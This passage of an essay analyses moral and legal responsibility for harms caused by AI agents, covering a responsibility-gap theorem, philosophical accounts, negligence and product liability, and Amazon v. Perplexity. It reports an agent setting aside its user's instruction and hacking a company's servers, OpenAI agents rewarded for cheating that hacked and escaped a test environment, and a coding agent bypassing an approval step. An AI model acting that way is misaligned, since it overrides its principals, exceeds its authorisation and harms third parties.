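Tibebu and Shemtaga define compound autonomy as executive autonomy multiplied by epistemic autonomy. The idea is that a supervisor cannot predict an agent's actions when they both occur without her approval and depend on beliefs she does not share.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop that contains at least one human and one AI agent. For example, a shop manager might use three agents, one to forecast demand, one to set prices and one to order stock. She changes her sales targets after seeing the orders, and the forecasts change in response. One month the loop produces a run of price cuts that bankrupts a small supplier.

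The proof excludes everyone outside the loop, on the grounds that their actions do not affect this outcome. To predict the price cuts, each member of the loop would have to predict agents whose behaviour is partly hidden. If *a* is the lowest compound autonomy among those agents, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, so by the second axiom nobody's share can exceed 1 − *a* either. In a loop of *n* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). When *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1 and the shares cannot satisfy the fourth axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the "accountability horizon".

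The shop's loop has four members, so its threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75. Suppose each agent has an executive autonomy of 0.8 and an epistemic autonomy of 1, for a compound autonomy of 0.8. Each member can then bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.8, which leaves 0.2 that belongs to nobody. Now suppose the manager gets a tool that gives her some insight into what the agents believe, and their epistemic autonomy falls to 0.875. Compound autonomy falls to 0.7, and each member's maximum share rises to 0.3. Four shares of 0.3 would make 1.2, so all the responsibility can be assigned, for instance as a quarter each.

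Tibebu and Shemtaga say that transparency cannot close the gap "at a fixed autonomy level". As the example shows, this claim rules out little, because transparency lowers autonomy as they define it.

The threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Larger groups have more members to share responsibility, which is nearly the opposite of Thompson's worry about many hands.

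### Does the theorem hold up?

The proof gives an upper limit on what people can foresee, so it cannot show that they foresee enough. In the shop at 0.7, each member's foresight could be as high as 0.3, but it could also be 0.1, and the shares would then add up to only 0.4. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1 when they argue that an acceptable division always exists below the threshold. A gap could therefore open at lower levels of autonomy than they say. They also ran simulations on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that these test the model's internal consistency, not its fit to real systems. The autonomy scores in their hospital and trading examples are invented, and both fall below the threshold.

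The shares also need not go to people. In the shop at 0.7, the manager can bear at most 0.3, so at least 0.7 has to go to the three agents. Anyone who agrees with Sparrow that machines cannot bear responsibility will count that 0.7 as missing too. At 0.8 the missing part would be 0.8, so on his view crossing the threshold changes rather little.

A more serious problem is that the cap on foresight does not account for how likely the outcome was to begin with. Suppose that, as far as the manager knows, the third agent is equally likely to place any of its possible orders, and nine out of ten of them would bankrupt the supplier. She cannot tell which order it will choose, but she can be 90% confident that the supplier will fail. At an autonomy of 0.8, the proof would still cap her foresight at 20%. A formula in Tibebu and Shemtaga's appendix includes the outcome's prior probability, but that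 probability drops out of the result on which the theorem depends, so the theorem as stated fails for harms that were likely all along.

The second axiom gives strange results for unlikely harms, even when no AI is involved, because it treats foreseeing a risk as though it required predicting the result. Suppose that one drunken journey in 500 injures someone. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian could have predicted the injury with a probability of 1 in 500, so the axiom would limit his share of responsibility to 0.2%. Most people would blame him far more than that, because he knew he was taking a serious risk and had no right to take it.

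The cap often does not apply in law either. Under strict liability a party can owe compensation for harm it could not have predicted, and under joint and several liability a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves cite joint liability as a precedent for what should replace individual shares above the threshold. These rules determine only who pays, so they do not close Danaher's retribution gap.

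The theorem also misses the cases that first made people worry about gaps. Matthias's vehicle and Sparrow's aircraft act without any feedback loop between the machine and a person, and Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that groups without such loops are "always governable". Alice was asleep, so she was not in such a loop either. OpenAI's agents did influence one another in loops, but those loops contained no humans. It is not clear why the absence of humans should matter, since the arithmetic does not depend on having a human member.

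Excluding everyone outside the loop is just as awkward, because it is justified only if nobody outside influences what happens inside. The developer who trained the shop's agents and the executive who let them set prices both influenced what the agents did, and a bankrupt supplier would probably want to question them.

The model's threshold depends only on executive and epistemic autonomy, not on evaluative autonomy, its measure of goal divergence. So, in the model, a gap can arise even when agents' goals exactly match their principals'.

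Executive autonomy depends on what the supervisor would approve, but "approved" has an unusual meaning here. If there are ten possible actions, an action counts as approved when the supervisor would have chosen it with a probability of more than 5%. An agent that scores 0.8 takes four out of five of its actions outside this approved set. An ordering agent that finds a cheaper supplier the manager had never heard of may be acting without approval in this sense, even if she is delighted with the result. The score is therefore closer to a measure of surprise than of disobedience. A well-aligned agent that pursues its principal's goals by unexpected means can produce the kind of gap the theorem describes, while a badly aligned one produces no gap as long as it takes only the expected steps.

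## The view that people and organisations remain responsible

Philosophers who deny that AI creates responsibility gaps mostly accept that nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do, but they deny that this excuses the people behind it. Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives the example of a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm. Its owner can neither predict nor control it, but if he chooses to use it and it hurts someone, he is responsible. Unpredictability alone therefore doesn't create a gap, and the machine's autonomy would have to remove the owner's responsibility in some other way.

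### Two decisions, not one

Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, thinks that Matthias and Sparrow fail to separate the decision to use machines that nobody understands or controls from the decision to hold nobody responsible for what those machines do. A society could use such machines and still hold people responsible. In her view, people create accountability through shared expectations. The public expects engineers to answer for their work partly because engineers wrote codes of conduct that encouraged that expectation.

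Johnson also argues that funders, regulators, manufacturers and customers all influence which machines reach the market, so technical progress does not inevitably lead to uncontrollable machines. If a responsibility gap opens, it will be because some of these groups successfully pushed for it. She worries that people who discuss such gaps as inevitable make others more comfortable with them.

Matthias could accept this and reply that the arrangement would be unfair. A town could make its mayor answer for every burst pipe, but that wouldn't make the bursts his fault. Johnson cites writers who deny that fairness requires control. Some point to strict liability, and others say that engineers' professional role includes answering for risky products. These examples show that we already hold people responsible for things they could not control, but they don't show that we are right to *blame* them.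 Her argument is much stronger for accountability, which she says is the kind of responsibility at issue.

This view also helps with agents that have no owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* points out that nothing technical prevents an AI from trading stocks through bank accounts it controls. But a person or organisation still has to let it have those accounts.

### Agents as junior partners

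Nyholm argues that most automated systems do not act on their own in the relevant sense. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but it does not choose to go to the supermarket, and someone can stop it or change its software. He compares the car to a child who rakes leaves on a parent's instructions while the parent watches.

In Nyholm's main example, an adult and a child carry out a bank robbery that was the adult's idea. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. The adult is clearly responsible. Nyholm thinks people who use machines are in a similar position to the adult, so we should ask which of them is *most* responsible. He suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who broadly understands how it works. Ownership and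 professional roles matter too.

Responsibility will sometimes lie with the developer. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) distinguishes agents that copy their users' attitudes to risk from agents whose attitudes the developer has fixed or tightly limited. If an agent that copies a reckless user gambles away his savings, much of the responsibility seems to be his. More of it falls on the developer if the developer chose how much risk the agent would take.

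Nyholm's comparison works only if somebody is supervising. The adult in the bank is standing next to the child, but Alice was asleep when her agent broke into Z's servers. In *Instrumental Robots*, Köhler offers a similar comparison with trained dogs, whose handlers are responsible unless the trainer did something wrong. *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) objects that this deals only with supervised machines, when the unsupervised ones are the hard cases. Nyholm concedes that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost control of robots altogether. Today's agents are often in between, because nobody watches each step, but somebody set the goal and somebody could have kept a closer watch. That seems enough to make Company Y and the developer candidates for responsibility, but not to show that either is to blame.

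### What would be bad about a gap?

According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Peter Königs argued in a 2022 paper that it is unclear whether and when responsibility gaps occur, and why they would matter morally if they did.

If nobody is to blame for harm caused by an AI agent, an insurance fund can still compensate the victims, and regulators can still inspect companies before anything goes wrong to keep them from becoming careless. That leaves the wish to punish someone. But if nobody deserves punishment, it is hard to see why it would be unjust for nobody to receive it, just as we don't think it unjust that nobody is punished when lightning strikes.

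But companies choose to deploy AI agents and make money from them, which is not true of lightning. A person harmed by a company's agent can reasonably ask why the company exposed her to that risk, and compensation from a fund doesn't give her an explanation. Königs's challenge therefore weakens the demand for blame more than the demand for an explanation.

### Missing control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) go further in *Artificial agents* and argue that responsibility gaps are impossible. They define a gap as a case in which a machine or organisation does something for which blame is fitting, but no human can be blamed. They argue that if blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and that there can only be a reason to do what is possible. It must therefore be possible to blame someone, so the definition contradicts itself.

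This probably does not refute Matthias. A bankrupt man arguably has a reason to repay his debts even though he cannot. Matthias also did not contradict himself, because he said that no person was fairly responsible for the machine's action and never said that the action deserved blame.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account of why people believe in responsibility gaps is more useful. Some people assume that every terrible outcome must be someone's fault, when it may have been an accident. Others stop looking for who is at fault too soon. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks distinguish operators, who contribute directly to what a machine or organisation does, from enablers, such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. In one of their examples, a mechanical failure injures a factory worker. The operators have an excuse because putting in the missing safety measures was the job of the safety officers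 and facility managers, who are indirectly to blame. A self-driving car has no operator, but its engineers may still have been negligent.

They think the real problem is a "control gap", meaning that an agent has less control over its actions than morality requires it to have, or at least to imitate. A drunk driver has a control gap even if he gets home safely, because he exposes other people to an unacceptable risk, while a careful, sober driver who crashes because the sun is in her eyes does not have one. A developer can therefore be at fault for releasing an unsafe agent before it has harmed anyone. Enablers can close the gap by giving people meaningful control over the agent, adding safety barriers or restricting where it operates. They could also try to turn it into a moral agent, but nobody knows how to do that.

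Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a low risk does not turn a wrong into an accident. An employee who makes far fewer mistakes than his colleagues is still responsible for the wrongs he commits. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that the acceptable level of risk may be lower for machines than for people. This does not fully answer the objection, because any harm caused by a machine that met the stricter limit would still count as an accident. A better reply is that the employee understands what he is doing and the machine may not. If an agent was safe enough and everyone behind it was careful, "accident" may be the right word, though the people harmed can still ask for an explanation.

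### Lending a machine the right to act

In the view of Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, people have a right to act without interference only if they respect the same right in others and can face blame or punishment when they don't. Machines do not meet these conditions, so they have no such right. But an autonomous machine is not much use if other people may stop it whenever they like. Its user therefore lends it her own right to act, and she is already responsible for its actions before it acts.

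The user can be a person, a company or a state. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke still hold manufacturers responsible whenever they were reckless or negligent. If the manufacturer has made a reasonably safe machine and told the user what they need to know, the user is responsible for what remains. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke also expect cautious users to favour safer products, which would give manufacturers a reason to make them.

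Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke have a rather weak kind of responsibility in mind. They compare the user to someone who helps an old man load a couch into his car and later learns that the old man was stealing it. The helper had no bad intentions and wasn't careless, but they think he is responsible in a restricted sense. Perhaps he should explain himself and help to get the couch back, but it would be odd to punish him. Yet they say that they are interested in blame and punishment, and that their theory deals with Danaher's retribution gap. A victim who wants to see someone punished will not be satisfied with this restricted responsibility.

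Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, describes a case that makes even restricted responsibility seem demanding. A worker presses a button that starts a fully automated car factory. The robots find that a part is missing and, instead of stopping, redesign the car and build it from other parts. Calderonio denies that the robots are responsible, but he also thinks it may be too much to hold the worker entirely responsible, since the worker could neither foresee nor control the result. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke could reply that the company is the real user, because the factory serves its goals. That reply is plausible here, but Alice can't make the same argument, because her agent was booking a class for her.

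### Accepting responsibility without fault

When nobody would otherwise be to blame for what an autonomous weapon does, a person could volunteer to be responsible. Champagne and Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a senior military commander should agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever autonomous weapons do under her command, which they call "blank check" responsibility. In their view, a commander could take on responsibility for robots much as a patient accepts some of the risks of surgery by consenting to it, or a lecturer acquires new duties by taking a job. Under their proposal, nobody who refused this responsibility could hold the post.

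The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. A commander who was at fault deserves blame whether or not she agreed to it, and if she wasn't at fault, agreeing cannot make her deserve it, just as a person does not become hateful by announcing that he is. Making her agreement a condition of the job doesn't help, because she has to sign before she can know what the weapons will do. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the proposal scapegoating. They add that it has little to offer in civilian life, where the owner of a self-driving car has no high office to give up.

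Kiener (2025) defends a more modest way of taking responsibility. People can make themselves *answerable* for a harm, before or after it happens, by declaring that they are, much as they can give permission by consenting. Google did something like this in 2016, when one of its self-driving cars hit a bus and the company said that it clearly bore "some responsibility". Such a declaration matters even if Google was not wicked, because the people affected then know whom to ask.

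The weakness of this proposal is that nobody has to volunteer, and those with the most to explain often have the best reasons to keep quiet. A few months after Google's crash, a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck, killing the man in the car. Tesla expressed sympathy but said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

Goetze's idea of vicarious responsibility applies whether or not anyone volunteers to take responsibility. *From Model Performance to Claim* (2024) describes it as responsibility for what another person or thing does, based on a "moral entanglement" between the two. Parents are strongly entangled with a toddler who misbehaves, and citizens are more weakly entangled with a state that does wrong. The stronger the entanglement, the stronger the duty to step in and answer for what happened. This fits how some engineers feel about the systems they build. But the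 strength depends on how central the relationship is to a person's identity, which could give the wrong result. An engineer who considers the agent her life's work would have more to answer for than an executive who barely thinks about it, even if the executive decided to release it.

### Answering for an agent one supervised well

Baum and colleagues tie answerability to the job of overseeing an agent, so their account does not depend on volunteers. In their example, a research leader's mail agent exposes a confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. Although her rules were good and she had checked the logs, she still has to answer for the leak, because keeping such drafts confidential was part of her role and she had the chance to take precautions.

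The philosopher David Shoemaker would disagree. On his view, people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and nobody can respond to a danger they could not foresee. Baum and colleagues borrow Kiener's reply that there are two kinds of opportunity. The research leader could not have stopped this particular leak at the time, but she could have taken precautions against leaks in general, which is also a way of responding to the reasons against leaking.

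Her answer might be a justification, which shows that she did nothing wrong, or an excuse, which admits a mistake but shows that she is not to blame for it. If she has neither, she may deserve blame. To work out who else should answer, Baum and colleagues distinguish four kinds of failure:

- *Specification*: the principal leaves something important out of the rules.
- *Translation*: the system cannot turn the rules into a form that the agent can use.
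- *Compliance*: the agent has usable rules but does not follow them.
- *Inspection*: nobody properly checks what the agent did.

The principal usually answers for the first and last, and the system's provider for the other two. Both can be fully answerable for the same harm, since responsibility "is not a pie" in which a larger slice for one leaves less for the other. This directly challenges Tibebu and Shemtaga's theorem, which requires everyone's shares to add up to exactly 1. Kiener accordingly argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap.

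Having many people who owe explanations may achieve little if the explanations are empty. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a company could write rules and file inspection reports that change nothing, and that proper oversight takes a lot of time. They conclude that nobody should deploy a high-risk agent until someone can properly oversee it. This is stricter than the word "answerability" suggests, and many companies would probably ignore it.

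### When the organisation is responsible but its members are not

Organisations can do things that none of their members wanted. Suppose a company will release an agent only if it is safe, secure and well monitored. Three managers decide each condition separately by majority vote.

| | Is it safe? | Is it secure? | Is it well monitored? | Would this manager release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
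| Manager B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Manager C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the company releases an agent that all three managers would have held back. Pettit and List argue from such cases that an organisation can be an agent in its own right. David Copp argues that if an organisation does something terrible and every member has a good excuse, it is hard to believe that nobody is to blame, so the organisation itself must be.

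Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think Copp reaches his conclusion too quickly. In their view, an organisation that cannot respond to moral reasons is no more blameworthy than a small child, however strongly we feel that someone should take the blame. They also suspect that when some members have an excuse, other members are often at fault. In this case, somebody designed a voting procedure that could approve a release nobody supported, and the managers could have discussed the release with each other.

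Still, a company is a much better candidate for responsibility than its AI agent. The company can explain its decisions through its staff, compensate victims and change its procedures. It can also combine information held by different employees, so it is reasonable to expect more foresight from the company than from any one of them.

### The moral crumple zone

People who insist that a human must be responsible may blame the wrong human. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a nearby operator takes the blame for a system she could not really control, which protects the company that built it.

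Tesla's statement may be an example. Nyholm thinks it makes sense to hold a driver responsible if he is actively supervising the car. But he also describes Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument that accidents in automated cars will be too rare for anyone to stay alert enough to prevent them. If they are right, the driver has a duty to be "always in control" that he cannot fully meet.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) offers a psychological explanation for this kind of blame. It proposes that people see an AI system as tightly constrained by its programming and role, and so see its human teammate as the one who could have questioned or overruled it. People therefore assign more responsibility to the human when they attribute less autonomy to the AI.

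Stressing the machine's autonomy might protect that person, but it can also protect the company. Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, argue that companies may have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are "agentic", because this can shift blame from the company to an opaque neural network. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares AI agents with employees. A company generally can't escape liability by saying that an employee acted autonomously, and the paper argues that the same should hold for AI agents. Applying one rule to both would also remove one reason to replace staff with agents.

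The paper studies whom mock jurors blame once they can no longer blame the AI. Suppose a juror first assigns 15% of the fault to the AI system. If its deployer should answer for it, the whole 15% should move to the deployer, and any that goes to the user or the victim instead has "leaked". So if the machine cannot take the blame, somebody has to make sure that its share goes to the right party.

### Who decided what at OpenAI

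In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it cannot pass responsibility to another company. No person chose the attack, but people at OpenAI made the decisions that allowed it to happen. The last column applies Baum and colleagues' four kinds of failure.

| Decision | Who made it | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| To train the research model for persistence and collaboration, with rewards that reinforced some cheating | OpenAI as developer | Compliance |
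| To run the test without the safeguards used in its products | OpenAI as deployer | Compliance |
| To include tasks that none of its models had ever solved, with no good way for an agent to stop and ask | OpenAI as user | Specification |
| To leave its monitoring software off for these tests | OpenAI as deployer | Inspection |
| To let the 27 June run continue | OpenAI, on the advice of its on-call responders | Inspection |
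| To resume testing on 7 July | OpenAI as deployer | Inspection |

Baum and colleagues' account fits OpenAI's test imperfectly. It concerns a single human principal and explicitly leaves out groups of interacting agents and principals that are institutions, and the test involved both. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's account applies more easily. The agents had a control gap before they reached Hugging Face, and OpenAI was the enabler with the most power to close it.

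The main argument for blaming the company as well as individuals is that its warnings were scattered among different teams. The people who led the response to the outage on 4 July may have a good excuse for missing the danger, since they did not know about the message board. OpenAI has a weaker excuse, because it could have made sure the warnings reached them.

The on-call responders are the obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone because they were close to the events and gave advice that turned out badly. But on the published facts, it would be unfair to make them answer for the model's training, the missing safeguards or the choice of tasks. They should explain their own advice, and OpenAI should explain the rest. It has begun to do so by admitting some of its failings. This is close to what Kiener means by taking responsibility afterwards, although OpenAI's admissions are not purely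 voluntary, since it faces lawsuits and investigators.

DeBardeleben agrees that organisations should answer for decisions like these, and does not want to move blame from the deployer to the model. But he objects that corporate liability doesn't explain what would have kept the agent from choosing the shortcut. Even if OpenAI accepted full responsibility for every row of the table, its next model might still break into another company's servers to pass a test.

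## How the law assigns liability for what an agent does

An AI agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or send it to prison. Anyone it harms has to seek compensation from a person or company. When Air Canada's chatbot misinformed Jake Moffatt about the bereavement fare, the airline argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for what it wrote. The tribunal found this argument "remarkable", ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website and ordered the airline to pay (*Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, The Business Times).

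*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is closed, and as a small claims decision it does not bind other courts. It was also an easy case, because a company had misinformed its own customer on its own website. In Alice's case, several companies helped make the agent, and neither Z nor the people whose files leaked had dealt with any of them.

### Suing for negligence

A person is liable in negligence if they had a duty to take reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. IMDA's working group analysed each stage of such a claim in Alice's case under Singapore law, which is similar on these points to the law of other common-law countries.

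Z must first show that the party it is suing owed it a *duty of care*. In Singapore this requires that some harm was foreseeable, that the two parties were closely enough connected, and that no policy reason weighs against a duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any party behind the agent could foreseeably harm Z. A close enough connection is harder to show. If Company Y owed Z a duty merely because its agent might reach Z's servers, it would seem to owe one to the whole world. One possible reply is that companies release agents for large-scale use and already have to keep them secure. Some members also thought that whoever has the most control over an agent ought to have the agent's potential victims in mind.

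The number of potential victims cannot determine whether a duty is owed, since carmakers owe one to pedestrians they have never met. But most of the losses suffered by Z and the victims of identity theft are purely financial, and courts in many countries are more reluctant to award compensation in negligence for such losses than for the physical injuries pedestrians suffer.

The next step is *breach*, which means falling below the standard of reasonable care. The group asked what each party could have done with the parts of the system it controlled. The developer could have trained the model to follow instructions, added limits against illegal acts and disclosed how often the model failed to ask for confirmation. Company Y could have tested the agent for the same faults and added safeguards if the results were poor. The tool maker has a good defence because its product worked correctly, unless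 the agent got in through a website that the tool should have blocked.

The group suggested holding Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She had told the agent to check with her, and having to watch it all night would defeat the purpose of using it. Z had taken industry-standard precautions, but if its security had been poor, a court could have reduced its compensation, and the people whose files leaked might have sued Z as well.

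It is still unclear how much care is reasonable when an agent can do almost anything on a computer. The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would set separate tests for deployers and developers. That seems sensible, since a deployer can choose where an agent works but cannot retrain the model.

Z must then prove *causation*, meaning that the break-in would not have happened without the breach. Suppose Company Y never tested whether its agent followed instructions to ask for permission. If even thorough tests would have missed the problem, Y's failure to test did not cause the break-in.

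The agent's written reasoning helps Alice because it records that the agent noted her instruction and set it aside, so clearer wording would probably not have stopped it. But a model's written reasoning does not always accurately explain why it acted, and the group did not settle how much weight a court should give it. The break-in could also have resulted from a combination of the model's training, Y's design and Alice's instructions. Victims may be unable to obtain the developer's code, and even with full access nobody can say exactly how many examples it takes to train a model properly. Some members thought victims would find it nearly impossible to identify what went wrong. Others replied that courts already handle difficult evidence and divide losses among several careless parties.

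Finally, the *type* of harm must have been foreseeable, though the defendant does not generally have to foresee how it would come about. For example, a company may not foresee that its trading agent will steal from other people's accounts, but it can foresee that the agent might lose people money, and that may be enough. Under this test, John, who pressed the button that started Mary's treadmill, could be liable for her broken arm if a reasonable person would have expected some physical injury.

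Company Y could certainly foresee that a booking assistant might make a wrong booking or an unwanted charge on Alice's card. The group thought that hacking a cloud provider was arguably an abnormal and disproportionate escalation. Some members replied that everyone knows agents do unexpected things, so even unexpected actions are foreseeable. This argument is too broad, because it would make a company liable for any harm.

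Victims' better argument is that similar cases keep happening. One member described a coding agent that fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent bypassed the approval step and released the fix. Apart from the hacking, this is very close to what happened to Alice. Since the attack on Hugging Face, a developer can hardly say it never imagined an agent breaking into another company's servers.

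If Z proves every step against Company Y, Y pays. If Z proves them against the developer too, a court divides the loss between Y and the developer. Alice probably pays nothing. But if everyone took reasonable care, Z and the other victims bear their own losses.

### Liability for a defective product

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for the harm its defective product causes, even if it was careful. Singapore applies this rule only in narrow contexts, such as consumer goods that do not meet safety standards. According to IMDA's paper, the rule does not cover losses arising from AI, so Z and the other victims would get no compensation under it.

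The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive goes much further, and covers AI systems that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but not carelessness. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. An assistant that breaks into servers to book a class is surely less safe than the public is entitled to expect. Company Y could be liable as the maker of the agent, and the developer as the maker of a component.

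Even so, the directive would do little for the victims in Alice's case. It compensates only individuals, so Z could not claim. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for their work, such as family photographs. A breach of privacy or a purely financial loss is not enough. Alice's agent exposed people's files without destroying them, so most of the identity-theft victims would have no claim.

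In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which might have helped people in the EU whose files leak in this way. It would have made fault easier to prove under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to what its AI system did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so these people have to rely mainly on national negligence law and data protection law.

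### Principals, employers and agents

In law, an agent is a person authorised to deal with outsiders on behalf of someone else, the principal. If a shop owner authorises a buyer to order stock, the owner must pay for it. These rules do not strictly apply to an AI agent because it is not a person. IMDA's group briefly considered borrowing them but chose to focus on contract and negligence.

The borrowed rules would work well if the agent had booked the class, since Alice authorised the booking and would owe the fee. They work badly for the hack, which she did not authorise.

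Employers have wider liability than other principals. They often have to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, including some that the employer has forbidden. So it matters whether an AI agent resembles an employee, but in Alice's case it is unclear whose employee it would be. Alice would be the employer of a human assistant she hired herself, while Company Y would usually remain the employer of a staff member it sent her. The agent seems closer to the staff member, because Y built it, chose its tools and offers it to thousands of people like Alice. A court that treated it as Alice's own hire would make her pay for a failure she had tried to prevent.

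### Paying without fault

A legislature could avoid most of these difficulties by imposing *strict liability*, which would make someone pay whenever an agent causes harm, whether or not anyone was careless. The common law already does this in some cases. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, an 1868 English case, water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay although he had not been negligent. The rule applies when someone brings a dangerous thing onto their land and it escapes.

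Some members of IMDA's group found this a useful analogy for agents that behave unexpectedly, but others were reluctant to call agents dangerous. That reluctance is reasonable for booking assistants. The analogy fits OpenAI's test much better, because the agents were very good at hacking and escaped from the closed environment the company had put them in.

The law on animals offers a way to draw this distinction. Traditionally, the keeper of a wild animal was liable for the harm it did, while the keeper of a tame one was liable for an attack only if he knew that animal was dangerous. A Harvard proposal would class AI systems by risk and ownership, much as medieval law classed animals. By that analogy, Alice's assistant might at first be treated like a pet dog. But once Company Y learned that its agents sometimes broke into servers, it would be like an owner who knows his dog bites.

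IMDA's group discussed a scheme in which one company would pay the victims first and the companies would later divide the cost, partly according to how much control each had. Z and the other victims would get their money without having to work out which company was at fault. Alice would probably pay nothing, unless the law made users contribute too.

Critics of the scheme worry that companies could owe unlimited amounts, because the harm from one agent can spread widely. The group considered capping the amount, restricting the scheme to high-risk uses or consumer products, and limiting claims to victims within one or two "hops" of the agent. Limiting claims by hops could be unfair. Depending on how the law counted hops, a limit of one might cover Z, whose servers the agent attacked, but not the people whose files were on them.

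Strict liability also seems less likely to discourage testing than some critics, including the Business Times, argue. They object that it treats careful and careless companies alike. Both would pay the same for each accident, but if testing works, the careful company would have fewer accidents.

### Whose state of mind counts?

Most of these rules allow a court to make someone pay without finding that anybody meant to cause harm, but many crimes and some civil claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. When a machine carries out a person's instructions, a court can usually look at what that person knew or intended. This is much harder when the machine departs from those instructions.

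Singapore's courts faced an early version of this problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and failed to update some security credentials, which cut its software off from outside market prices. As a result, a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine argued that the trades should be undone because they were a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had been watching, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program. He had not known of the mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw what had happened would have recognised it as a serious error.

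The majority's approach made sense for a program that follows fixed rules. It is much less useful for an AI agent, because nobody at Company Y or the developer had thought about breaking into Z. As IMDA's group recognised, looking only at the programmer's state of mind could let companies escape liability because their agents behaved unexpectedly. The dissenting approach avoids this, but it makes contracts less certain because parties cannot be sure which trades a court will think reasonable. It also offers little help with crimes, because a reasonable person's ability to recognise the attack on Z as a crime does not make anyone guilty of it.

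### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), a victim has to show that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information by doing so, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

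Amazon used this law against Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon had told Perplexity that the assistant was not welcome. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out while the case continued.

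On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order because Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim. The judges relied on how the assistant works. It takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the browser on the user's own computer communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person". Amazon's claim under a similar California law also failed, because that law too applies only to a person who accesses a computer or causes the access.

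The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could turn ordinary people who use AI browsers into criminals. FindLaw reports that Amazon asked on 18 August for the full court to rehear the appeal. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling stands, and the case is back in the district court.

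The ruling is narrower than a general rule that AI companies are not liable for their agents. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges' statement that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, including in tort, the area of law that includes negligence. Amazon can still set terms for its own customers. The result might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers, or for one that acts with less direction from its user. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman adds that a company might become the legally relevant actor if it does enough to help its users, though nobody yet knows how much is enough.

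If Company Y's agent had worked in the same way as Perplexity's assistant, through the browser on Alice's computer, then on the judges' reasoning Alice accessed Z's servers. But Perplexity's users wanted their assistant to shop at Amazon, whereas Alice was asleep and had told the agent to ask first, so she didn't access the servers intentionally. The agent chose to break in, but it is not a person. Company Y neither accessed the servers nor meant anyone to. No defendant therefore meets the whole definition of the crime, even though the break-in has all its outward features.

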